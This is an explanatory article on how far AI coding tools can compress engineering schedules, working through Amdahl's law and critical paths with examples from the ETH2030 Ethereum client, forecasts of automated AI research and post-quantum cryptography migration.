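# How far AI could shorten engineering schedules: the evidence from software and cryptography

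## How a speedup in one task changes a whole schedule

Large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code, now write much of the code in many software teams. They increasingly work as coding agents, which read a codebase, change it, run the tests, examine any failures and try again, over many steps and with little human input. The agent normally submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase. In code review, another engineer reads the change and asks for corrections before anyone merges it. Language models have also produced new results in cryptography, the study of how to keep information secret and authentic despite attempts to read or forge it.

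How much time faster coding saves depends on how much of the schedule was spent coding and whether other work was waiting for the code. An engineer who codes five times faster does not finish a five-year project in one year, because the project also includes testing, resolving disagreements, waiting for other people and persuading them to install the result.

People often confuse three quantities. *Task speedup* is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. *Output gain* is the increase in what a person or team produces per month, measured by a specific count such as merged pull requests or releases. *Schedule compression* is the planned duration of a whole project divided by its duration with AI.

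Suppose a change takes a developer two working days to write and then spends eight days in review, testing and the queue for the next release. A coding agent cuts the writing to 0.2 days, a task speedup of 10. The change now reaches users after 8.2 days instead of 10, a schedule compression of 1.22. The developer, who used to submit five changes in ten days, could now submit fifty. If the reviewers only have time for ten in that period, the number of merged changes doubles. A report on this team could correctly give the speedup as 10 for writing, 2 for merged changes or 1.22 for delivery time.

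Real measurements vary in much the same way. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied 5,305 records of its own staff's sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. It estimated that task speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across seven people, and treated these figures as a soft upper bound on their productivity gains. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) summarises results from Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that autonomous agents raised commits (saved changes to code) by 180% but releases by only 30%.

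Figures for schedule compression often come from single anecdotes. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of what AI lets developers do, reports that one participant drafted a 90-page document in 20 minutes and finished it, including review, in two days instead of two weeks, a fivefold reduction in working days. The 20 minutes were only about 2% of the two days, so drafting even faster would have saved almost no more time. Either drafting used to take most of the two weeks or the review also became faster, but the anecdote doesn't show which.

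### Amdahl's law

The rule that connects task speedup with schedule compression comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then an engineer at IBM, was arguing against machines built from many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions in production runs went on "housekeeping" of data, which seemed to have to run in sequence. Special-purpose machines might halve that share, but a cut to a third was highly improbable. Amdahl concluded that this overhead alone would hold any machine to five to seven times the sequential rate. The paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries Amdahl's name is

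S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original total time that the accelerated part took, s is how many times faster that part has become, and S is the speedup of the whole. The term 1 − p is the time nobody has touched, and p/s is what remains of the accelerated part.

If coding takes 40% of a project and AI makes it five times faster, then p = 0.4 and s = 5. The project now takes 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 of its original time, so the overall speedup S is 1.47. Even if coding took no time, the other 60% of the work would remain, so S cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

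| Share of original time (p) | Part 2× faster | Part 5× faster | Part 10× faster | Part takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 5.00 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 4.17 | 6.90 | 20.00 |

If AI speeds up 40% of the work fivefold, extending that speedup to 80% of the work shortens the schedule far more than making the original 40% instantaneous. Disputes over whether schedules can shrink severalfold are therefore largely about p, the share of the work that AI can accelerate at all. In *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems*, Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues (2026) report from inside Microsoft that even a tenfold improvement in coding productivity brought only modest end-to-end gains. Their remedy is in effect to raise p by building agents that also choose what to work on, help with review and handle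 incidents after release. They write that review remains mostly an open challenge.

The law extends to any number of parts. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) derives it as S = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …), where each w is a part's share of the original time and each s is that part's speedup. This form is useful because it also covers parts that slow down, which have an s below 1. If faster coding makes the other 60% of the project in the example above take a quarter longer, the whole project takes 0.08 + 0.75 = 0.83 of the original time, and the compression drops from 1.47 to 1.20.

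*Queue & AI* (2026) models a plausible mechanism for such a slowdown. AI drafts quickly, but human review misses some errors, which come back as rework, so most jobs get shorter and a few get much longer. In a standard queue, the average wait depends on the average *square* of the job time, so long jobs raise it disproportionately. Suppose one reviewer receives an average of eight jobs every ten hours, at random moments, and each takes an hour. The average wait is two hours. If instead nine jobs in ten take half an hour and one in ten takes four hours, the average job is 15% shorter, but the average wait rises to about 2.3 hours.

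The best-known objection to Amdahl's law is that it assumes a fixed amount of work. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speedups above 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for programs whose serial share was 0.4% to 0.8%. Amdahl's formula would limit those programs to speedups of roughly 110 to 200. The difference arises because people run bigger problems on bigger machines, which increases the parallel work but not the serial work. Gustafson therefore measured speedup against a hypothetical single processor doing the enlarged job.

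The same choice of measure arises when AI speeds up part of an engineer's work. In a May 2026 note, METR (2026) imagined an engineer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests, each taking an hour, until AI halves the time for a pull request. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. If the engineer still spends four hours on each task, the new day's work is four documents and eight pull requests, which would once have taken twelve hours, a gain of 50%. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two. Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas give these same percentages, respectively, for a task that takes half the day and becomes twice as fast. If AI makes pull requests five times faster, the gains are 67% and 200%.

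Amdahl's formula applies to the schedule of a project with a settled scope, because the amount of work is fixed. A team with a long backlog is closer to Gustafson's case, where the amount of work grows with the speedup, so its output can grow a good deal more than the duration of any one project shrinks.

### The critical path

Amdahl's law also assumes that the parts run one after another. In most projects some parts overlap, so the finishing date depends on the *critical path*, the longest chain of activities in which each must wait for the one before.

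The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, illustrates this in *Best Practice 6* with the example of finishing a house. Flooring takes six days, then kitchen cabinets take two and plumbing fixtures three, for a total of eleven days. The laundry-room cabinets take one day and are installed alongside the kitchen ones, so they have a day of *float*, meaning they can slip by a day without moving the end date. Installing them in an hour would not shorten the schedule. Halving the flooring time would save three days. Cutting the kitchen cabinets from two days to two hours would save only one day, because the plumber would then have to wait for the laundry-room cabinets, which would now be on the critical path.

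For a schedule, p has to be a share of the critical path. Coding might take 40% of a team's working hours but a much smaller share of the schedule, if most of it happens while the team waits for somebody else's decision. It can also take a larger share of the schedule than of the hours, if everyone is waiting for one difficult module.

Overlapping tasks can also shorten a schedule without making any task faster. A team can start writing code before the specification is final, at the risk of having to discard some of it. That risk is easier to accept when code takes less work to write, a benefit the simple formula leaves out. But the benefit has limits. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), which discusses chip design, distinguishes the time to construct a candidate, the time to establish the case for accepting it, and the time to make or observe a physical commitment. These overlap but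 advance at different rates, so speeding up only the first can leave the schedule limited by the other two.

### The life of a cryptographic protocol

Cryptographic protocols are a hard test for any claim about shorter schedules, because so much of the work is not coding. Such a protocol is a set of rules that computers follow to exchange messages so that outsiders cannot read or forge them. The most familiar example is Transport Layer Security (TLS), which protects the connection between a browser and a website. A new protocol typically passes through seven stages.

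| Stage | Who does it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Research and design | Cryptographers in universities and companies | A published design that has survived the first attempts to break it |
| Specification | The designers, with protocol engineers | A text so exact that strangers can write compatible programs from it |
| Security proof | Cryptographers and specialists in formal methods | An argument that an attacker who breaks the protocol must also solve a problem believed to be hard |
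| Implementation | Software engineers, often in several independent teams | Programs that pass their tests and work with one another |
| Audit | Outside security reviewers | A report of flaws, and repairs for the serious ones |
| Standardisation or agreement | A standards body, or the developers and operators of a shared network | A published standard, or an agreed date for switching on the change |
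| Deployment | Software vendors, website operators, users | Enough parties run the new version to retire the old one |

Some of these stages have to wait for others. Auditors need code that has nearly stopped changing, and operators of a shared network will not switch before they agree on what to switch to. The timing of the proof is more flexible. The TLS 1.3 working group started in 2014 at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and it invited researchers to analyse its drafts before release. With earlier versions of TLS, much of the scrutiny came after deployment. A flaw found at any point can send the work back several stages, so some stages in the table may have to be repeated.

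Standardisation can take years by itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been choosing post-quantum algorithms, which should resist attack by quantum computers. According to NIST's *Workshops and Timeline*, it called for proposals in December 2016 and accepted 69 submissions a year later. It cut these to 26 in January 2019, announced its first choices in July 2022, published drafts in August 2023 and published three standards in August 2024. The process took seven years and eight months from the call for proposals to the first standards, including 25 months after NIST announced its choices. A fourth standard, for the signature algorithm FALCON, was still in development when NIST updated its page *PQC Standardization Process* in June 2026. Some of this time was spent waiting and some on cryptanalysis, the search for attacks, but the dates alone do not show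 how much each took.

Even a revision of a protocol already in use can wait months for publication after most of the drafting is done. Draft 14 of the revised TLS 1.3 specification, Rescorla (2025), is dated 13 September 2025. The published standard, Rescorla (2026), *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, followed in July 2026. In between, the RFC Editor, which prepares IETF documents for publication, sent the author questions and handled small changes, as its *RFC-to-be 9846* records. It also placed the text in a cluster of documents, which could mean further delays.

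The checking stages increasingly use *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that code or a protocol meets a written specification. A proof is machine-checked if a small trusted program has verified every step. Many people write such proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A proof is only as reliable as the specification. Wang writes that a hardware proof establishes a property of a model under stated assumptions, and that the specification may still be incomplete or wrong.

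The size of a change also doesn't predict how much of a proof will need to be redone. *Proposal*, a message to the TLS working group, suggested that a rotating panel of researchers judge which changes need a new analysis. It noted that a small, optional change may require a fundamentally new security model, while a large one may be easy to check.

This checking exists because an error here does more harm than in most software. A broken protocol usually still delivers messages, so ordinary testing and use don't reveal the flaw, while attackers have every reason to look for it. Fixing the flaw can't make a leaked secret private again. Flaws can enter at several stages. In slides for an IETF meeting, Bhargavan sorted attacks on TLS into cryptographic weaknesses, errors in the protocol's logic and bugs in implementations.

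Repairs are slow as well, because both ends of a connection have to understand the same protocol. TLS 1.1, published in 2006, contained a countermeasure against an attack that timed how long a server took to reject a malformed message. Its designers knew that a small timing difference remained and believed nobody could exploit it. In 2013 two researchers exploited it, and the repair took about 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL, a widely used implementation. Websites are also slow to drop old versions of the protocol. In February 2018 a survey of about 150,000 sites found that roughly 90% still supported TLS 1.0, which dates from 1999.

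## The case that multi-year schedules can shrink severalfold

Ethereum is a public ledger that thousands of independently run computers keep in agreement. Each runs a *client*, a program that applies Ethereum's rules. Developers change those rules through *forks*, upgrades that operators must install by an agreed date. The Ethereum Foundation's *strawmap*, a draft plan for the protocol, includes seven forks by 2029, roughly one every six months. Its maintainers assumed "human-first development" but added that AI-accelerated research and development "could significantly compress schedules". ForkLog reported that Justin Drake, one of the maintainers, announced the plan on 25 February 2026. A day earlier, another developer had announced a working client meant to cover Ethereum's roadmap to 2030 and beyond.

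### The ETH2030 experiment

The developer, Jiayao Qi, who posts as YQ, had bet Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin that one person could build such a client with coding agents. The result, ETH2030, has about 702,000 lines of Go code and covers 65 roadmap items.

Accounts of how long the project took differ, partly because they count from different days. EtherWorld's *ETH2030* gives two weeks, counting from Qi's bet to the announcement. According to Bitcoinist's *Ethereum Roadmap Could Advance Faster With AI, Vitalik Buterin Says*, Qi said the building took roughly six days, $5,750 and 2.77 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). Qi's project page, in the March copy at ecosyste.ms' *ETH2030* (2026), gives about eight days, $7,100 and 3.42 billion tokens. The higher totals probably include work after the launch, since Qi was still changing the code in late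 March. Both dollar figures cover the model but not Qi's time.

The project page lists 811,000 output tokens, little more than one per line of code, but a line of Go normally takes several. Either the logs omit most of what the model wrote, or many of the lines came from somewhere else. The line count is therefore a poor measure of how much the agents built.

ETH2030 passed all 36,126 of the official state tests, which check how transactions change the ledger. But it used go-ethereum, an established client that Qi imported as a library, to execute transactions under the existing rules, so the result mainly shows that Qi connected go-ethereum correctly. It is weak evidence about the 25 or so features that ETH2030 implements itself, such as faster agreement on blocks. For those, Qi relied on the project's own tests and on trials in small private networks.

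Qi's announcement also said that the client "syncs with mainnet", the live Ethereum network, but according to the project page it had only started up there and begun looking for other computers. It had got through about 33% of the chain on a public test network, and 4% of the state, the record of current balances and data. The page marks all 65 roadmap items as complete, although the client uses ordinary hashes in place of the zero-knowledge proofs that should let one computer check another's calculation without repeating it.

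Nobody had formally audited the code, and Qi warned people not to use it with real money. Bitcoinist lists other gaps that Qi openly acknowledged. The consensus logic, which keeps the computers in agreement, had never been tested on a live chain. The cryptographic code ran 10 to 100 times slower than production code, and the planned 200-fold increase in computing capacity remained highly speculative.

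Qi produced a rough implementation, which is only one stage of a protocol's life cycle. The work didn't include a security proof, an audit, an agreement among operators or a deployment. EtherWorld notes that new clients often take international teams years to build, but those teams produce finished clients. Nobody knows how long a human team would have needed for an equally rough prototype, so we can't calculate from the experiment how much AI sped up the task. It does show that one person can now produce a prototype this broad in about a week.

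### Buterin's prediction and advice

Buterin, who helps maintain the strawmap, called ETH2030 "quite an impressive experiment" with "massive caveats". Qi had built it without finished Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the documents that specify each change. Buterin expected "lots of critical bugs" and probably some stubs, placeholders where the AI had not tried to write the full feature. But he wrote that even this had been "far outside the realm of possibility" six months earlier, and that the trend mattered more than the prototype.

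Buterin concluded from that trend that people should be open to the "possibility (not certainty! possibility)" that the roadmap will be finished much faster than they expect, and to a much higher standard of security. Hoffman (2026) quotes this in *Vibecoding Ethereum's Roadmap* as the main lesson of the episode. The prediction is hard to test because it has no date. In a post that COIN360 dates to 4 July 2026 and Moomoo reproduces, Buterin still expected the parts of Lean Ethereum, a planned rebuild of the protocol, to arrive over three or four years.

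According to Bitcoinist, Buterin advised taking half of AI's benefit as speed and half as security. The security half would go towards more test cases, formal verification of everything and more independent implementations of the same rules. Buterin still expected a lot of hard work on bugs, but guessed that it could happen "5x faster and 10x more thoroughly".

Buterin didn't define "half", and the time saved depends heavily on what it means. Suppose AI makes all the work on a project four times faster. The team could do twice as much work in half the time, a schedule compression of 2. On this reading, a threefold compression requires a ninefold speedup. Or the team could use half of the time AI saves, which is 75% of the original schedule, for extra checks. The project would then take 62.5% of its original time, a compression of only 1.6, and the compression could never reach 2, however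 fast the tools became. Getting both Buterin's extra security and a schedule several times shorter therefore requires a speedup well above the desired compression.

Yellow's *702,000 Lines, 65 Roadmap Items, Two Weeks* reports that Buterin thinks total security is impossible because it would require code to match exactly what its developer had in mind. But he argues that verifying specific, well-defined claims about code can already remove more than 99% of the harm that would result if those claims were false.

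### From one prototype to a general argument

Design errors take longer to fix when they are found late, so a quick prototype that exposes one before the audit can save more time than it took to write. Qi presented ETH2030 as a useful stress test of the roadmap because it raised hard engineering questions now rather than years later. Building it exposed close dependencies between upgrades, for example between changes to the price of operations and plans for faster agreement on blocks. Nobody has measured how much time such discoveries save. Some of the same questions also come up without any code. The Foundation's strawmap began as a discussion starter at a workshop in January 2026, where the dependencies between upgrades were an especially good source of topics.

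Agents can also work in parallel. Qi's project page lists nine main sessions with Claude Code and 957 by sub-agents, which the main agent starts for separate pieces of work. One person could direct work that would once have needed a team. This shortens a schedule only where the pieces don't have to wait for each other, and the strawmap shows many upgrades that depend on earlier ones. To keep forks frequent, Ethereum's developers also normally limit each one to two major upgrades, one to how computers agree and one to how they execute transactions. Seven forks at six-month intervals take three and a half years. Compressing that threefold would mean a fork every two months, or about three times as many upgrades in each. ETH2030 suggests that writing first drafts of the code need not prevent this, but a one-person experiment can't show whether developers and operators could keep up.

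The most important part of the argument is Hoffman's claim that "the tools that accelerate building also accelerate hardening". If that is right, AI can speed up much more of the schedule than coding alone, including most of the testing and auditing. If AI sped up only coding, Amdahl's law would keep the compression small for any project where coding is a minor share of the work.

There is real evidence that AI can do some of this checking:

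- Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, reports that people who adopted a similar AI-run testing process immediately found bugs in their software. Some were bugs that a plain request to audit the code had missed. One pair of engineers also found faults in the specification of HTML, the language of web pages, and in the three biggest browsers.
- The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, has a family of algebra libraries for which people write only the specifications. AI agents write both the code and the proofs that it meets them, and the results already compete with the best unverified libraries.
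- One of Buterin's collaborators used AI to produce a machine-checked proof of a difficult theorem behind the security of STARKs, a type of zero-knowledge proof.

A much shorter audit of a whole protocol is an extrapolation from these cases. People still wrote the specifications for the algebra libraries, and a model that gets a rule wrong can write faulty code and then a test that the code passes. More independent implementations would help, as Buterin suggests, because when two programs disagree, at least one has an error. reth2030's *Ethereum 2030 vibes, but Rust* describes a second prototype, inspired by ETH2030, but doesn't present it as complete. However, if the same model writes every version, the versions may share mistakes. Attackers also have these tools, so some of the extra checking will only keep pace with them.

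Finally, tools improve while a project is under way. Suppose a project needs 48 months of work without AI, and AI makes that work twice as fast in the first year and four times as fast afterwards. The team does 24 months' worth of work in the first year and the rest in six months. The project takes 18 months, so the schedule shrinks by a factor of 2.67, rather than the factor of 2 expected from the initial speedup. Long projects gain most, because more of their work remains when the better tools arrive.

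Waiting time weakens the effect. If the last 12 of the 48 months are a wait that no tool can shorten, the same improvement raises the compression only from 1.6 to 1.78. The tools have improved quickly so far. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved a median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The forecast was for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. But a plan that relies on the tools of 2028 still depends on a forecast being right.

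### The forecasts of November 2026

The boldest forecasts rest on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces better AI sooner. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

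Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the current acceleration due to AI. They translate this into a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that much acceleration by November 2026 below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. They then estimated in several ways when the automated researcher will arrive.

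| What they extrapolated | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, continuing in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speedup that staff report from AI | Mid-2028 |
| The trend in how far AI automates Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speedup that each point on a broad index of AI capabilities brings | July or December 2027 |
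| Their earlier model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

These five dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because several depend on data from one company and some on its staff's reports of their own productivity. The February date moves later when the model must also match the smaller acceleration of May 2026. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They have not determined why their earlier model was wrong.

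Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to a similar view, though he had until recently expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. He cites the same METR study and Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

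Patel's other main evidence comes from mathematics, where AI went from barely solving high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous, in 88 hours in 2026. Patel argues that AI research suits these systems even better, because researchers can measure whether a change makes a model better at predicting text it has not seen, and the change is valuable even if nobody understands why it works. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel predicts that automated research will compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year, but also says that current AI is still worse than people at almost everything.

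Others read the same evidence more cautiously. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) finds that compounding acceleration would bring superintelligence within a year, but calls this a naive extrapolation. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a roughly twofold speedup without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest claims that such shortages slow progress, though one could still do so later. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will yield AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%.

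Engineering schedules could shorten even if none of these forecasts comes true. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) rejects the prospect of general superintelligence but expects models to become superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years, which would be enough for the argument about building and testing.

The forecasts are also weaker evidence about cryptography than about AI research. Patel's argument depends on quick, numerical feedback, such as how well a model predicts new text. Cryptographers can measure how fast an algorithm runs, but they have no comparable score for whether it is secure. If a search finds no attack, the algorithm may be secure, or nobody may have thought of the right attack yet.

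## The case that fixed stages keep schedules long

Extra engineers do little to shorten several stages of a project, such as waiting for somebody to think of the right attack. Coding agents affect a schedule much as a large supply of cheap engineers would, removing the delays caused by a shortage of engineering labour but not the others. By Amdahl's law, once coding is fast enough, a project takes about as long as its fixed stages.

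If the fixed stages take four years of a five-year project, a model that writes all the code in an afternoon shortens the project to four years, and no later model can shorten it further. Someone can therefore accept every forecast about AI coding and still believe that fixed stages keep schedules long. Refuting this argument requires showing that the stages are not fixed.

### Why some stages resist extra labour

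Public scrutiny takes time because a failure to find attacks is weak evidence of security until many people have looked. NIST's first post-quantum selection took 92 months. NIST spent about 12 months waiting for submissions, 55 choosing among them and 25 turning its choices into standards. It is also selecting additional signature algorithms. The first two rounds of that selection ran from November 2023 to May 2026 and left nine candidates for a third, according to an unofficial count by the website Live in the Future.

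Certification adds another wait. US federal agencies generally have to use cryptographic modules validated under a standard called FIPS 140-3. These modules are the hardware or software units that perform encryption and hold keys. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and a government programme reviews the results. Campbell's paper on post-quantum cryptography (PQC), *Mythos-Class Frontier Models and PQC Migration* (2026), lists this validation among the certification processes that take years rather than months, but gives no average time. Military radios may also need to be recertified if new firmware changes the signals they transmit.

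Independent parties also have to agree. A bank can't switch a payment connection to a new algorithm until the payment network supports it too, and the network has its own budget and priorities.

Some hardware can't run the new algorithms. Campbell imagines an old tactical radio that sends about 256 bytes per frame. The ciphertext of ML-KEM-768, a post-quantum method for agreeing on keys, takes 1,088 bytes, so it needs at least five frames, while the older exchange fitted into one. The new code also needs 30 to 80 kilobytes of memory, which the radio may not have free, and the radio's encryption chip can't speed up the new calculations. Better software can reduce some of these demands, but other devices can't switch until they are replaced.

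Operators introduce changes in stages because some faults only appear in use. If payroll runs once a month, operators can't learn within a week how a new system behaves over three pay runs. A code review backlog is different, because more reviewers, human or AI, could clear it.

### Campbell's compressed migration

All five kinds of delay occur in the migration to post-quantum cryptography, which requires organisations to replace the public-key algorithms that a large quantum computer could break. Ivezic (2026), in *How Much Can AI Help With PQC Migration?*, notes that a US executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until the end of 2031 to change their signatures. NIST has proposed disallowing the old algorithms by 2035.

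Campbell, an independent researcher, argues that models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, could shorten the migration of the most exposed systems to between two and four years. Campbell compares this with five to ten years for a small organisation and twelve to fifteen or more for a large one. Those longer figures cover a full migration, so the ratio between them and the shorter figure doesn't measure how much AI would shorten the schedule. Campbell presents the argument as a hypothesis, and wrote in May that no large organisation had yet completed a migration with a frontier model's help.

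The claimed savings differ a good deal between the five phases.

**Discovery** means finding every place where an organisation uses vulnerable cryptography. Campbell expects it to shrink from 6–18 months to days, and considers this the best-supported claim. The main evidence is that Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits for a version of Firefox, compared with two by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Campbell reasons that writing exploits and compiling inventories require the same kind of reading of large codebases. But a model can write a working exploit even if it misses many others, whereas an inventory has to be nearly complete. Campbell typically requires 95% coverage of the systems in scope before this phase can end.

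**Planning** means choosing replacement algorithms, working out what will break and putting the changes in order. An AI model could simulate the larger messages before anyone writes code. Campbell doesn't estimate the time saved and calls the evidence moderate, because models reason well about dependencies in ordinary software but nobody has measured how well they do this kind of planning.

**Execution** means changing the code, firmware and certificates. A model can draft changes to many subsystems at once, whereas specialist teams can handle only a few. Campbell says this case has the weakest empirical support but the strongest theoretical support. Test environments, approvals, certificate authorities and vendors' release dates still limit how many changes can go ahead at once.

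Validation should benefit from faster test writing and failure analysis. Campbell excludes from this benefit both specialist work, such as checking whether a device's timing leaks its keys, and FIPS 140-3 validation itself.

**Assurance**, the monitoring after the switch, starts sooner but does not get shorter.

Campbell also leaves internal change approvals, periodic government authorisations and hardware replacement on their existing timetables. The April version, *Mythos-Class Frontier Models as System-Level Disruptors in Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*, made the same concession. In the May paper's table of claims, Campbell assigns low uncertainty only to the claim that these external timetables will *not* shrink, and high uncertainty to the window of two to four years.

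That window is also closer to a deadline than to an estimate of how long the work takes. Its upper end depends on how soon attackers can freely download models as capable as Mythos Preview. Campbell calls the window an "upper bound on available time rather than a calendar forecast". The longer baselines come from two of Campbell's earlier papers, though Campbell notes that NIST also expects the transition to take at least a decade.

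### Ivezic's reply

Marin Ivezic, who runs the consultancy Applied Quantum and has led migration programmes, accepts the long baselines but already includes AI in an estimate of 10 to 15 years for a large enterprise. The estimate assumes that AI sorts the results of discovery and drafts plans, code changes and tests. Subtracting AI's savings from it would therefore count some of them twice. But the estimate can only include the tools that Ivezic had in mind, so it doesn't rule out further savings from better ones.

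Ivezic gives these durations for a large enterprise:

| Stage | Duration | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate and budget | 3–12 months | Persuading the board and competing for money |
| Setting up the programme | 3–6 months | Appointing staff and a steering committee |
| Discovery | 12–24 months | Mostly getting permission to inspect systems |
| Strategy and planning | 6–12 months | Experts checking each AI-drafted recommendation |
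| Pilots | 6–12 months | Trials on less critical systems |
| Full migration | 3–7 years | Change approvals and vendors' releases |

In discovery, the technical analysis might take a team two to four months, and AI cuts that to weeks. But if analysis takes two months out of twelve, or four out of 24, even eliminating it entirely would shorten discovery by a factor of only 1.2. The rest of the time goes to negotiation, such as when a payments division refuses access during an audit or a factory needs four months to confirm that the scanning tools won't disturb its machines.

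Campbell has the weakest evidence for the longest stage in this table. A model can write a code change in minutes, but a board that meets weekly or every two weeks has to approve it. The change then goes through staging and testing before it gets a slot in production. An enterprise also can't migrate its hardware security modules, the devices that guard its most important keys, until the vendor supplies new firmware.

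Ivezic estimates that AI can compress work that makes up perhaps 15 to 20% of a programme's total effort. If all of that work were on the critical path of a 13-year programme, and the schedule shrank in proportion to the effort saved, cutting the work by 80% would save between 1.6 and 2.1 years. Ivezic expects a saving of months, because much of the work runs alongside slower work or has to wait for it.

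Campbell and Ivezic disagree mainly about p, the share of the schedule that AI can speed up. According to Ivezic, the journal version of Campbell's paper assigns eight years to work that AI can compress and two to work that it can't. If the two parts ran one after the other and AI made the first four times faster, ten years would become four. Ivezic says that in real programmes the proportions are "close to reversed". With two compressible years and eight fixed ones, the same speedup would leave 8.5 years. The two could therefore agree about what the model can do and still differ by 4.5 years on the schedule.

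Neither split rests on published measurements. Campbell labels the eight and two years as assumptions, and Ivezic calls the 15 to 20% illustrative. Ivezic's first-hand experience of such programmes is a good reason to take the reply seriously, but Ivezic also runs a firm that advises on them. Ivezic's criticism of the comparison itself is stronger because it doesn't depend on private experience. Campbell's fast scenario introduces the model while also covering fewer systems, adding staff, reorganising management and overlapping the phases. A fair test would make those other changes without the model and measure how much time they saved.

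Both authors give organisations much the same practical advice, which is to start now, use AI heavily for the technical work and expect attackers to do the same. They also accept that writing code faster with AI doesn't speed up certification or hardware replacement. According to an IEEE Computer Society article, organisations can't realistically finish so large a migration on time without AI. That can be true even if Ivezic is right about the schedule, since an organisation may need AI to finish at all and still need ten years.

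### Erdil's case for slower automation

Ivezic says the argument holds "until we have autonomous organizations". AI that could run whole organisations might negotiate access, manage vendors and prepare the board's decisions. How long these stages remain fixed therefore depends partly on how soon such AI arrives.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects an automated AI researcher to arrive later than the forecasters who predict one in 2027 do. In the November 2026 discussion hosted by Patel, Erdil said they disagreed mainly about a *software-only singularity*. In this scenario, the feedback loop behind the boldest forecasts continues with roughly fixed computing power and real-world data, because each generation of AI uses them more efficiently, and perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence in this scenario,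 and gives it a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years.

This argument resembles the one about fixed stages, except that the limits are computing power and data rather than certification and agreement. Cheap researchers greatly speed up AI progress only if better ideas can make up for a lack of the inputs that researchers don't produce. Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the same discussion that limitations such as AI's need for large amounts of data will disappear fairly quickly once AI fully automates the research.

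Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A large enterprise that began a migration of 12 to 15 years in 2026 would finish between 2038 and 2041, so on Erdil's median, people would still run much of the programme for most of that time. On Kokotajlo's view, full automation could arrive while the enterprise was still looking for its old cryptography. Erdil still expects AI in 2027 that can beat any video game on the distribution platform Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's earlier timelines were longer. In April 2025 they ran to 2045 or later, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), though that date may not refer to the same milestone.

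### How fixed are the fixed stages?

Only a few of these delays are physical, such as the time factories need to make new security modules and the difficulty of changing a chip in a satellite. Campbell says that hardware replacement follows procurement and end-of-life cycles, but much of that delay is about money, because an organisation can replace a working device early if it is willing to pay.

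Other delays are deliberate. Comment periods, pilots and gradual rollouts give people time to notice mistakes. The people who set these delays can shorten them by accepting more risk, and they may soon have reason to. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that US security agencies and, separately, eight large technology companies have urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Governments can also set deadlines too early for the usual timetable. A 12-year programme that began in 2026 would finish three years after NIST's proposed cutoff of 2035, so some organisations will miss the date or some usual steps will have to change.

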